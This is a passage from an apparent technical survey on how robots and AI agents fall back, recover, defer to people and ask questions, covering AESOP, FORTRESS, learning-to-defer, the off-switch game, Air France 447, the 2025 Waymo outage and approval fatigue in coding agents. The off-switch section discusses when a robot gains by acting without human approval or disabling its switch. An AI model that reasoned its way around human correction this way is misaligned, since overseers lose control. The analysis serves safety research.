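The limit on the delay is hard to meet. The simulations allowed 1.5 seconds, but in the hardware tests, GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds on average and GPT-4 took 18.9. The simulated planner looked only 4 seconds ahead, so GPT-4's answer would have come long after the plans had ended. Newer models may be faster, but a lost connection can delay an answer past any limit. Sinha and colleagues don't specify what the drone should do when an answer is late, so designers should choose a default branch of the tree in advance.

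If only one recovery set is within reach, the model also has little to choose from. In the simulations, the planner therefore kept at least two within reach during normal flight, though the proof doesn't guarantee that this is always possible.

The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the model chooses well. In a test on written descriptions of scenes around an air taxi, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of dangerous anomalies and 10% of harmless ones when it reasoned step by step. When it had to answer immediately, it caught 65% of the dangerous ones. Llama 2, a much smaller model, did little better than guessing, calling for a fallback in 52% of dangerous anomalies and 46% of harmless ones. The test covered only whether to fall back, and the researchers note that the choice among fallbacks needs further study.

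Even so, a model with GPT-4's error rates could be useful. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 alarms are real. Compared with landing at every alarm, using the model would prevent 891 needless landings but miss about one real danger. That is an improvement unless missing a danger is more than about 810 times as bad as a needless landing.

### Preparing fallbacks before an alarm

AESOP's recovery sets are fixed places that engineers enter beforehand, whereas FORTRESS starts from general descriptions, such as "empty flat roofs" for a drone or "vacant road shoulders" for a car, and finds matching places as the robot travels. An image-and-text model marks suitable spots in the camera picture, and the system converts them into coordinates using depth measurements. This takes about 6 seconds but runs in the background during normal operation.

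Also in advance, another model lists types of failure that could occur in the area, such as "near human" or "high temperature." The system turns each type $\phi$ into an embedding $e_\phi$. To judge a location $x$, it detects the objects nearby, computes an embedding $e(x)$ of their description and calculates

$$\theta_\phi(x) = \Delta_\phi - \left(1 - \frac{e(x)\cdot e_\phi}{\|e(x)\|\,\|e_\phi\|}\right).$$

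A positive value means that the description is close enough to that type of failure to count as hazardous. The system sets the threshold $\Delta_\phi$ from descriptions of safe scenes, so that only a small, chosen share of them would be flagged. In one test, a four-legged ANYmal robot in a room under construction treated a person and a ladder as safe on their own, but flagged a person standing on a ladder as a possible worker injury.

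When an alarm comes, FORTRESS searches for a path to one of the stored places and rates each path by its most dangerous point. If it finds no safe path, it tries another place or another type of fallback. On the drone's computer, the hazard check took 0.011 seconds and planning took 1.28 seconds, so there is still a delay. Unlike AESOP, FORTRESS doesn't adjust normal flight to keep the stored places within reach, so the two methods could complement each other.

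Ganai and colleagues compared the hazard check with asking a language model about each scene on the spot. The table shows balanced accuracy, which averages the share of dangerous scenes a method catches and the share of safe scenes it accepts. The boat and car scenes were written descriptions, and the ANYmal scenes came from the real robot.

| Method | Boat | Car | ANYmal robot |
|---|---|---|---|
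| FORTRESS, Voyage AI embeddings | 97% | 89% | 73% |
| FORTRESS, OpenAI embeddings | 81% | 90% | 66% |
| FORTRESS, Qwen2 embeddings | 72% | 78% | 90% |
| Asking GPT-4o | 76% | 61% | 64% |
| Asking o3-mini | 83% | 83% | 87% |
| Asking o4-mini | 76% | 86% | 85% |

The best version of FORTRESS beats the best language model in every column, but which version is best changes from column to column. A team that picked Voyage AI for its results on the written scenes would have got only 73% on the real robot, well below o3-mini. On the robot, FORTRESS with Qwen2 caught 82% of dangerous scenes and accepted 98% of safe ones, while o4-mini caught all the dangerous ones but accepted only 70% of the safe ones, so asking a language model may still be better if there is time and a missed hazard would be very harmful. FORTRESS has a clearer advantage in speed, since the language models took half a second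 to three seconds per scene.

In a simulated city, FORTRESS produced safe plans to land a drone on a roof in more than 90% of attempts. A version of AESOP's planner, given the same landing places, avoided collisions but led the drone close to a fire truck and into a rooftop party. Another method kept 4 meters away from every object and often found no route. FORTRESS kept that distance only from hazards and allowed the drone within 2 meters of ordinary objects.

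A real drone then had to choose among model buildings, including one on fire, one with a construction site on its roof and one with parked vehicles. It landed on a roof garden. This is encouraging, but it was a single demonstration in which external cameras supplied the drone's position.

FORTRESS can work out where to land, but engineers still decide that landing is a suitable fallback. It could also miss a hazard unlike any failure type on its list. Longer lists helped in tests of up to 50 types, though the improvement leveled off.

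### Trying fallbacks in order

A robot can also try several fallbacks in a fixed order. Wang, Loo and Hsu (2025, *InFeR*) built such a system for a four-legged Spot robot that steers by camera. When the monitor raises an alarm, the system computes which parts of the image contributed most to it. If those parts are on one side, the robot turns toward the other. Otherwise it backs up by replaying its recent movements in reverse. It calls for human help only after a set number of failed attempts.

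The table shows how often the robot responded correctly in 20 trials of each situation. In the comparison version, the robot chose its recovery moves at random.

| Situation | Correct response | Informed moves | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras blacked out | Call for help | 100% | 100% |
| Dead end | Call for help | 95% | 75% |
| Blocked, with a way out nearby | Get free | 75% | 55% |
| Moving obstacle suddenly close | Get clear | 85% | 55% |

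Knowing where the trouble lay helped the robot most with moving obstacles, which leave little time to correct a wrong move. The robot also completed a 300-meter route through an indoor plaza and a park without human help, recovering from trouble with clutter, a corner and an unfamiliar railing.

Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, propose a different order. In their design, a robot considers several possible actions, and a fixed safety check rejects any that would cause a predicted collision, exceed the robot's limits or leave it too little room to brake. If no action passes, the robot works through a four-step ladder:

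1. Stop safely.
2. Back up to the last state in which at least one action was acceptable.
3. Plan again, with more candidate actions.
4. Ask a person to take control.

The robot moves down the ladder until a step succeeds. This makes sense only if success means the robot can resume its task, since a safe stop should always be possible.

Zhong and colleagues argue that designers should report how often a robot falls back as well as how often it collides, because a robot that constantly stops is safe but useless. Their simulated tests, with 600 runs for each version of the robot, support this. A version that picked at random among the actions that passed a safety check collided in 7% of runs, while a version that ranked actions using learned predictions, with no safety check, collided in 9%. But the random version completed only 31% of tasks, against 59% for the other, and got stuck more than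 twice as often.

With the check but no ranking, the robot collided in 4% of runs and fell back in 11%. Adding the ranking cut collisions to 3% and fallbacks to 8%, and raised task success from 55% to 62%. The results include only one fallback rate per version, so they don't show how often each step of the ladder solved the problem.

Stopping first is right when standing still is safe and the robot doesn't know what is wrong. The Cruise car needed to stop first after its collision because it didn't have the information that moving required. Moving first is better if a hazard is approaching or the robot's current position is dangerous. In one of the Spot tests, the robot backed up and then turned away when a pedestrian passed close in front of it.

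Calling for help should come first when the robot's own attempts have little chance of working. Suppose an attempt takes $c$ seconds and succeeds with probability $p$, and human help takes $H$ seconds and always works. Trying first takes $c+(1-p)H$ seconds on average, so it saves time only if

$$p > \frac{c}{H}.$$

If backing up takes 3 seconds and help takes 2 minutes, backing up is worth trying when it has at least a 2.5% chance of working. But if each attempt also has a 1% chance of causing damage as bad as a 10,000-second delay, the required chance rises to 86%.

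With blacked-out cameras, the chance of recovery is practically zero. The Spot robot still took 5 seconds to call for help, because its rules required it to use up its attempts first. It would do better to recognize that a camera is blacked out and call for help immediately.

### Robot arms that undo their last moves

Much of the 2026 research on recovery concerns robot arms, which can often recover by reversing their movements. In *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026), the arm retraces its path toward an earlier position, and the same controller tries again. The method needs only examples of the controller's own successful and failed runs, not human demonstrations of recovery. *SafeLoop* (2026) estimates how likely a hazard is and how soon it will occur, and can return the arm to a stored safe position. The tests used three learned controllers, in simulation and on physical robots.

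*FLARE* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of robot error. If only the arm is in an unfamiliar position and the objects are still arranged as the task requires, the robot can retry from there. If the objects are out of place, it needs a separate skill to reset the scene, because reversing the arm won't put back a glass it has knocked over.

Other methods evaluate a recovery before committing to it. *Imagining Recovery* (2026) goes back to the last familiar moment in a run, simulates what the controller would have done from there, and derives a short recovery plan before the arm moves. *ForkCast* (2026) decides at regular points whether to make a repair and, if so, which one. For instance, changing the camera angle may help if something hides the target, but not if the arm is already moving toward the wrong place.

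Recovery can greatly improve a robot's success with unfamiliar objects. In *ReCoVLA* (2026), researchers replaced the objects in three tasks with others of a different shape or appearance. The average success rate was 10.0% without recovery and 53.3% with it. Nearly half the attempts still failed, so the robot needs another fallback for when recovery fails.

### When the model choosing the fallback is also unreliable

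An obvious objection to all these methods is that they are circular. The robot needs a fallback because its learned controller can't handle the situation, but another learned model has to choose that fallback and may not be able to handle the situation either.

When the Spot robot failed to get free, it was sometimes because it had misjudged where the trouble was and moved back into the obstacle. *SAFECAST* (2026) notes that alarm thresholds set only from familiar runs can become unreliable when the images or instructions change. It improved detection in changed conditions by adding deliberately altered images and instructions to the data used to set the thresholds, but engineers have to think of the alterations in advance.

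A drone's controller may never have encountered a burning landing pad, but a language model's training text probably describes many fires. This different knowledge is the main reason to use a language model here, and it is a good one. However, the model relies on another component to describe the camera image, and that description can be wrong. In tests of AESOP's fast check on simulated driving scenes, accuracy was 94% with correct descriptions but at most 70% with those from the object detector, which had been trained on real photographs and often misread the simulated images. The slower model would be working from the same errors if it received the same descriptions.

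Another option is to limit what the model can choose. In AESOP, the model picks only from recovery sets that the planner has already shown to be reachable, so a bad answer can't send the drone on an impossible maneuver. Zhong and colleagues apply the same principle to every action. Their learned model can reorder the acceptable actions but, however badly it performs, can't approve one that the fixed check has rejected.

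This is only a partial answer, because a reachable place, such as a field on fire, may not be safe. The fixed check also covers only the hazards its designers included. Zhong and colleagues list some that it can miss, such as a transparent obstacle, a heavy load that lengthens the stopping distance, and a person who steps in after the check. Even in simulation, their full system collided in 3% of runs. Limiting the choices therefore protects against physically impossible plans, but much less against misjudging what is dangerous.

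A robot can also check whether its risk estimate is reliable. In *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026), a robot arm learned to insert a USB connector, and a separate recovery controller took over when the predicted risk was high or when the system had too little relevant data for that prediction to be reliable. The arm averaged 15 unsafe events, such as excessive force, over a three-hour training session. It averaged 35 with an earlier method that considered only predicted risk, and 32 with a version of the new system that lacked the reliability check. The benefit was smaller in a simulated task with a metal nut, where the new system had 13% fewer unsafe events than the earlier method.

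The reliability check is learned, so the objection applies to it too. With distracting objects and different cable layouts, the system detected only 57% of the USB runs that went wrong, compared with 82% under familiar conditions. Shithil and Liu acknowledge that their method can't guarantee safety.

A third model added to check the second could also be wrong, so the system eventually needs a default, such as hovering or braking, that doesn't depend on a learned judgment. It should use this default when the model choosing the fallback responds late or with low confidence. A model should override the default only if doing so leads to fewer or less serious mistakes. Suppose a drone's usual emergency landing field is unsafe in 2% of emergencies, while a language model picks an unsafe site in 5%. If the mistakes are equally serious, the drone should use the field unless there is specific evidence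 that it's unsafe, such as smoke rising from the grass.

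## Handing the decision to a person

The system can also defer to a person, whose knowledge didn't come from the same training data. Deferring hands over the whole decision, whereas asking a question only gets the system a missing fact. A drone that only needs to know whether the gray patch below is concrete or water can ask its operator. To defer, it would send the operator the camera picture and hover until the operator chose a landing place.

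Deferral is more useful when the system can't identify what it is missing, but it demands more of the person, who has to understand the situation well enough to decide. The person can take full control of a machine or make a single choice. For example, a remote worker might decide whether a driverless car may cross a junction but leave the steering to the car.

### When the person is more likely to be right

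Chow's rule gives every abstention the same penalty, whatever happens to the case afterwards. But the person who receives the case may get it wrong. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, therefore proposed "learning to defer", in which the penalty for handing over a case depends on how well the person would handle it. Their example is a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, and does badly on the kind without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at spotting that kind, the model should answer even when its confidence is low.

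Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved which rule makes the fewest errors. Let $p(x)$ be the chance that the model's best answer to case $x$ is right, $h(x)$ the chance that the person's answer is right, and $c(x)$ any extra cost of involving the person, measured in errors. The system should defer when

$$p(x) \le h(x) - c(x).$$

Suppose a clinic has 100 pigmented and 100 unpigmented growths to classify. The model classifies 92% of the pigmented growths correctly, and the doctor 99%. For the unpigmented growths, the model is right 70% of the time and the doctor 60%. The table compares this rule, with the cost of the doctor's time set to zero, with one that defers to the doctor whenever the model is less than 90% sure.

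| Rule | Pigmented | Unpigmented | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defer when the model is unsure | Model decides, 8 errors | Doctor decides, 40 errors | 48 |
| Defer when the doctor is likelier to be right | Doctor decides, 1 error | Model decides, 30 errors | 31 |

The two rules send the doctor opposite halves of the 200 cases. If each case she reviewed took time worth as much as avoiding a tenth of an error, her advantage of seven percentage points on the pigmented growths would be too small to justify her time, and the model should handle all 200.

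The person's strengths should also affect how engineers train the model. Mozannar and Sontag describe a simple model that can't learn two groups of cases at once, and an expert who never errs on the larger group. If the model is trained alone, it compromises between the groups and does poorly on both. Training it together with the deferral rule lets it specialize in the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. Madras and colleagues add that if the person is biased against some group, a less biased model should defer less often on that group's cases. Their experiments showed gains in accuracy, fairness or both, but used simulated decision-makers because data on real decisions were hard to get.

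Both methods estimate the person's accuracy from past decisions, and for an out-of-distribution input there may be few or no past decisions on similar inputs. Her general knowledge is a good reason to expect her to recognize a burning landing pad when the drone's software doesn't. That knowledge doesn't help if smoke hides the pad from the camera, because she sees the same picture. The formula also makes her accuracy depend only on the case, but it may depend just as much on how tired she is and how many other cases are waiting.

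### The off-switch game

Engineers can program a machine to defer, but a capable machine that pursues a goal may have a reason to get around the person, who could stop it from reaching the goal. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, examined when such a machine would do better, by its own goal, to let a person switch it off. Their model has five premises:

1. An action the robot is considering has some value $U$ to a human, positive or negative. She can't fully write down her preferences in advance.
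2. The robot's goal is to do what is best for her, but it is uncertain what $U$ is.
3. The robot moves first. It can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and wait.
4. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off. A rational human lets it go ahead exactly when $U$ isn't negative.
5. Waiting costs nothing, and her choice is the only further evidence about $U$ that the robot can get.

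Acting at once is worth $E[U]$ on average. Waiting is worth $E[\max(U,0)]$, because she blocks the action whenever it would harm her. The advantage of waiting over the better alternative is therefore

$$\Delta = E[\max(U,0)] - \max(E[U],0),$$

which is never negative. It is above zero whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

Suppose a software agent proposes to delete some files. It estimates an 80% chance that they are clutter, in which case deleting them is worth 10, and a 20% chance that someone needs them, in which case deleting them is worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 8 − 4 = 4. Waiting for a rational human to decide has an expected value of 8, because she would block the deletion if someone needed the files. The advantage of waiting is therefore 4. If the agent were 98% sure that the files were clutter, the advantage would shrink to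 0.4.

Waiting can help only if the human's choice depends on $U$. If she pressed the switch at random, a press would carry no information about $U$, and waiting could never be better than both acting and switching off.

People make mistakes, which weakens the result. Suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, whatever the stakes. Waiting is then worth $8 - 12e$, so the agent that is 80% sure should still wait unless she errs more than a third of the time. The agent that is 98% sure should act without her if she errs more than about 4% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more forgiving model, in which she errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's estimate of $U$ follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, they show that

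$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(\text{overruled}).$$

Here $\pi'(U)$ measures how quickly her chance of allowing the action rises as its value rises, and $P(\text{overruled})$ is the chance that she goes against the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait when it is uncertain and the human is discerning, and more reason to act alone when it is confident and the human is erratic. Their example of the second case is that a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

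A robot that knows nothing about what people want is useless, so a designer can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. They also acknowledge that if the robot had another source of information, it might gain by disabling the switch, learning more and then deciding for itself. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a follow-up in which the human first communicates her preferences, likewise found that when the human is imperfectly rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

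The game gives a good reason to build uncertainty about human preferences into a machine, but little insight into how well people make decisions. The human in the game knows what the machine is proposing and has as much time as she needs, while people who take over from real machines often have neither that knowledge nor that time.

### Why takeovers fail

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described the problem in industrial control rooms. Automation leaves the operator with two jobs, monitoring it and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires the manual skill to stabilize the process and enough understanding of it to diagnose the fault. But people lose skills they don't use, as she observed in a passage quoted in *Ironies of automation* (2020), a commentary on her paper. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a later reassessment, summarizes her first irony as the operator's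 contribution becoming more crucial as the control system becomes more advanced.

Automation also handles the easy cases, so the operator's rare turns at the controls tend to come when something unusual is happening.

A 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, covering 129 studies, found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over from an automated car. In a 2017 simulator experiment by Eriksson and Stanton, drivers took from 2 to 26 seconds when nothing was urgent. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 100 meters in 2.7 seconds and more than 900 meters in 26. UN Regulation 157 gives the driver at least ten seconds, which is more than enough for the average driver but not for the slowest in the simulator experiment.

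These times also measure only when the driver resumes control, which they can do without knowing why the car stopped driving itself.

### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. The BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, published the official account in its *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). Ice crystals had blocked the pitot tubes, the probes that measure airspeed. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the flight control system reacted as designed, rejecting the unreliable data, disconnecting the autopilot and automatic thrust, and reverting to a mode with fewer protections against dangerous maneuvers.

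The monitor was right, and the fallback handed control to two trained pilots. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* recounts that less than a minute later, their inputs had taken the aircraft outside its safe flight limits. It stalled, meaning its nose was too high relative to the airflow for the wings to produce enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Neither copilot called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, and neither had been trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude.

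The captain was resting when the autopilot disconnected. The chief investigator, Alain Bouillard, said the two copilots never understood that they were in a stall, and that only an experienced crew with a clear understanding of the situation could have stabilized the aircraft (DW). The stall warning made the situation harder to understand. It stopped when the measured airspeed became so low that the computers treated the readings as invalid. When the pilots lowered the nose, which was the right correction, the readings became valid again and the warning came back.

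The crew took over at night without warning, just as the instruments became unreliable and some of the usual protections disappeared. But the aircraft had been in steady cruise, and holding the same nose angle and thrust would have kept it safe for a while without airspeed data. A backup controller that did only this, like the fallbacks that work without vision, could have given the pilots time to work out what was wrong before they had to fly the plane themselves.

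### The San Francisco outage of December 20, 2025

The crew of Air France 447 had to take over a decision they weren't ready for, while in San Francisco hundreds of cars needed decisions from the same group of people at once.

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of a city, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its driverless taxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. But sometimes a car would send a remote worker a request to confirm that it could go, then wait for an answer. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* explains that remote workers advise on the safest action but don't drive the cars, and that the car typically proceeds after getting the advice.

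Waymo (2026) gave its account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. The city replied two weeks later in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together they give this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Waymo detects the first dark signals, and its cars cross them without notable trouble |
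| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| 5:00 p.m. | Confirmation requests begin to far exceed their usual volume |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and meets a stopped Waymo car, which delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for another fire, and a Waymo car blocks one of their units |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
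| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives the most reports of trouble with driverless cars |

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, so they could evidently handle most such junctions. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early on, when its fleet was much smaller.

During the outage, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops that lasted two minutes or more and met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. In more than 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo cautions that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The car at the substation was blocked well before the surge in requests, so the backlog can't explain every incident.

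Emergency dispatchers also had to wait to reach Waymo. They called its hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Meanwhile, the city's 911 operators were receiving about 40% more calls than usual. SFMTA counted 42 reported incidents with driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It considers its count too low because staff put their regular duties first. Seven of the incidents involved blocked buses or other transit vehicles, one of which was delayed 41 minutes. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had to move, while the city documented at least four.

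Waymo attributed the delays to the spike in requests, though experts had at first suspected that the outage had cut the cars' cellular connections. Koopman called the problem an "operational management failure" and not, apparently, a software failure in the cars (Fortune (2025)). This seems mostly right, although the cars were designed to wait in the road for an answer.

### Why the helpers fell behind

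Waymo hasn't disclosed how many remote workers it has for each car, so the figures here are invented. Suppose a fleet of $N = 800$ cars has 20 helpers, who each take 30 seconds to handle a request. Together they can handle $C = 40$ requests a minute. On a normal day each car sends one request an hour, which makes about 13 a minute for the fleet, so the helpers are idle two-thirds of the time. If the requests are independent, the number typically varies by only about four from one minute to the next. The fleet would practically never send more than 40 in a minute, and a manager might decide that there are too many helpers.

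In a blackout the requests all have the same cause. Suppose each car now needs confirmation after every $T = 5$ minutes of driving. If all the cars kept moving, they would send 160 requests a minute, four times what the helpers can handle. But a waiting car sends no new requests, so the backlog grows only until the cars still moving send 40 a minute. By then 200 cars are moving and 600 are standing still. The average time from a request to its answer is

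$$W = \frac{N}{C} - T = \frac{800}{40} - 5 = 15 \text{ minutes}.$$

When the formula gives a negative number, as it does on a normal day, there is no lasting backlog. After just five minutes of blackout conditions, about 380 cars would be waiting.

Hiring 10 more helpers would cut the wait only to about 8 minutes. Preventing the backlog would take 80 helpers, most of whom would have little to do on any other day. Reducing the number of requests is cheaper. If the cars needed confirmation at only one in six of those junctions, the original 20 helpers could keep up. But if confusing scenes made each request take a minute instead of 30 seconds, the wait would rise to 35 minutes. Stopped cars also cause congestion, which may prompt other cars to ask for help.

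The order in which helpers answer requests also matters. With 20 helpers, one becomes free every 1.5 seconds on average, so a car blocking an ambulance could get help almost immediately, instead of after 15 minutes, if its request went to the front of the line. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith suspected that companies' systems for sorting and assigning requests are inadequate and can make delays much worse than a staff shortage alone would. He also pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so helpers might have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

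It also matters where a car waits. If cars pulled over before asking, the same backlog would mostly delay passengers, not ambulances.

### What changed after the outage

Waymo told the regulator that it had added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also now mark an area as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context, so they need fewer confirmations. According to the SFCTA, the county transportation authority, the company apologized at a hearing of the city's Board of Supervisors on March 2, 2026, and said it had increased training for its hotline staff and created a system for prioritizing problems.

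The authority counted at least 63 instances in which workers had to retrieve cars. It also reported that Waymo and city officials agreed that the company relied too much on first responders to remove its disabled cars. Waymo declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic, how many remote operators it had relative to its fleet, or when it would have more capacity. Without these figures, nobody outside the company can do the queue calculation with real numbers.

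Marking an area should help in the next blackout because it removes requests that the cars mostly didn't need to make. But it also removes a check on those crossings, so it is an improvement only if the cars can cross dark junctions safely without it. This change and the new alert apply only to traffic signals. In an earthquake, many cars would send requests about rubble, crowds and closed roads, and the prioritizing system and extra staff would matter more. SFMTA asked regulators to require emergency plans that grow with each company's fleet, and joint exercises with city agencies to test them.

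### Approving without reading

A helper can also fail by answering too readily. Coding agents, which write software and run commands on a user's computer, often stop to ask permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users of that coding agent approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are probably safe. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, so they don't approve every kind of request as readily.

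Anthropic also ran a more direct test, in which a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, and the share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have caught 89.6%.

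The company was arguing for replacing manual approval with that automated check. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than ordinary users, who might catch more. Still, the difference between 13.6% and 89% is large, and the decline during a session is what one would expect if people stop reading.

In the off-switch game, this decline can remove the reason to wait. Suppose a user rejects 3% of harmless requests and 17% of dangerous ones. For the agent that was 80% sure about the files, waiting is worth 4.44 and acting at once is worth 4. If the user's rejection rate for dangerous requests falls to 5%, waiting is worth only 3.96, slightly less than acting at once. The user's approvals then carry almost no information, so the agent gains nothing by interrupting.

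Reviews of finished code show a similar but weaker trend. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. From the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest, comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. Yu and colleagues couldn't rule out that the agents' code had improved. Even in their latest reviews, people approved only 42% of the agents' changes.

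People who are careful in one task aren't necessarily careful in another. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did so more often than those who didn't, which suggests warnings alone won't solve the problem.

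The problem lies partly in the requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. Permission requests typically show a command, not what it will do to the user's files. A user who approves a short command that runs a setup script, for example, allows whatever code the script contains. Some users respond to hundreds of requests by turning them off. A designer who takes past approvals as a sign of trust could make this worse. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the pressure to keep working.

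An agent can ask for approval less often without reducing oversight. Experienced Claude Code users skip step-by-step approval more often than beginners do, but they also interrupt the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*. Watching for trouble may suit people better than approving every command, provided they can stop the agent before it does something irreversible.

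### What a good handover contains

The person taking over should be able to find out quickly:

- what went wrong, and which information is no longer reliable
- what the system is doing now, and which parts of it still work
- what the person has to decide, and by when
- what each option would do, and whether anyone could undo it
- what the system will do if nobody answers

The message to the crew of Air France 447 might have been that airspeed was unreliable, that the aircraft was flying level, and that they should hold its present nose angle and thrust. A coding agent might tell the user that a command will delete 14,000 files, 200 of which have no backup. A longer message can be worse, since someone with ten seconds to act can't read a full report. If one fact would settle the matter, the system should ask for that fact instead of handing over the whole decision.

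The system also has to keep itself safe until the person is ready. For a car, this may mean pulling over before it asks for help, and for an aircraft, it means continuing to fly steadily. The time allowed should suit a slow responder, because a limit based on the average would be too short for drivers who need 20 seconds. If the person doesn't respond, the system needs a fallback that doesn't depend on anyone.

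Whoever runs the system should plan for many requests at once, put urgent ones first, and give the people who answer them regular practice at taking over. The operator can also include an occasional request with a known right answer, as in Anthropic's test, as long as approving it has no effect. The share of these that people get right estimates $h(x)$ in the deferral rule under real working conditions. If a person's share falls during a shift, that person needs a break or fewer requests, and until then the system should rely less on their approval.

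## Asking a question

An agent that asks a question still makes the decision itself, but it has to work out what information it lacks and whether getting that information would be worth the interruption.

### When an answer is worth the interruption

An answer is useful only if it could change what the agent does. Let $C(a)$ be the cost of action $a$, and $r$ the reply to the question. The expected gain from asking is

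$$G = \min_a E[C(a)] - E_r\Big[\min_a E[C(a)\mid r]\Big].$$

The first term is the expected cost of the best action without an answer. The second is the expected cost when the agent chooses its action after hearing the reply. If $G$ is greater than the cost of interrupting someone, the agent should ask.

Suppose a drone has to land, and the gray patch below it has a 90% chance of being concrete and a 10% chance of being water. Landing on concrete carries a penalty of 5, landing in water 100, and flying on to a field 12. Without an answer, landing on the patch has an expected penalty of 14.5, so the drone should fly to the field. If its operator can identify the patch, the drone lands there nine times out of ten and flies to the field otherwise, for an expected penalty of 5.7. The answer lowers the expected penalty by 6.3, so if asking adds a penalty of 2, the drone should ask.

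If landing in a nearer field meant a loss of only 4, the drone should land there whatever the patch is made of. Asking would then have no value, even though the drone would be just as unsure about the patch. Asking is also less valuable when the answer is unreliable. With the original field, its value would fall from 6.3 to 4.8 if the operator misjudged the patch one time in ten.

Asking a question interrupts the helper and makes the agent wait for an answer. A question that is normally worth asking may not be worth the wait when hundreds of other machines need the same helpers.

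An agent can ask about three kinds of thing:

- What the user wants: if someone asks for "the bowl" and there are two, only she knows which one she meant, though her past choices may give a clue.
- Facts: anyone who knows can say whether a gray patch is concrete, and a better sensor might settle it too, so the agent should compare asking with looking for itself.
- Permission: an agent that is about to delete files may need approval from someone with the authority to give it. Even if it correctly predicts that the owner would agree, it doesn't yet have her permission.

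A user's choice or approval doesn't settle a question of fact. If a robot asks which bowl to put in the microwave and the user picks the metal one, she has told it what she wants, but not whether metal is safe to microwave. Similarly, someone who approves a deletion may be assuming that there is a backup. If the agent doesn't know whether one exists, it should find out before asking for permission.

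### How KnowNo decides when to ask

A user tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The metal one could damage the microwave or start a fire. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, use this case to introduce KnowNo, a method for robots that plan with a language model. At each decision, it works as follows:

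1. The language model writes four possible next steps, labeled A to D. The system adds a fifth, E, for "an option not listed here".
2. The model receives the list as a multiple-choice question, and the system records the probability it gives to each letter.
3. The system keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold. These options form the prediction set, a list calibrated to contain the right option with a chosen probability.
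4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose among them.

The letters are there because a language model's probability for a whole sentence depends heavily on the sentence's length. A long description of the right step could score lower than a short description of a wrong one.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, the method that set the alarm threshold in the taxiing experiment. Engineers collect $N$ example cases and label the right option in each. If $\hat f(x_i)_{y_i}$ is the probability the model gave to the right option $y_i$ in case $x_i$, that case gets the score

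$$\kappa_i = 1 - \hat f(x_i)_{y_i},$$

which is high when the model thought the right option unlikely. To succeed in a share $1-\epsilon$ of new cases, the engineers calculate

$$\hat q = \text{the } \frac{\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon)\rceil}{N} \text{ quantile of } \kappa_1,\dots,\kappa_N.$$

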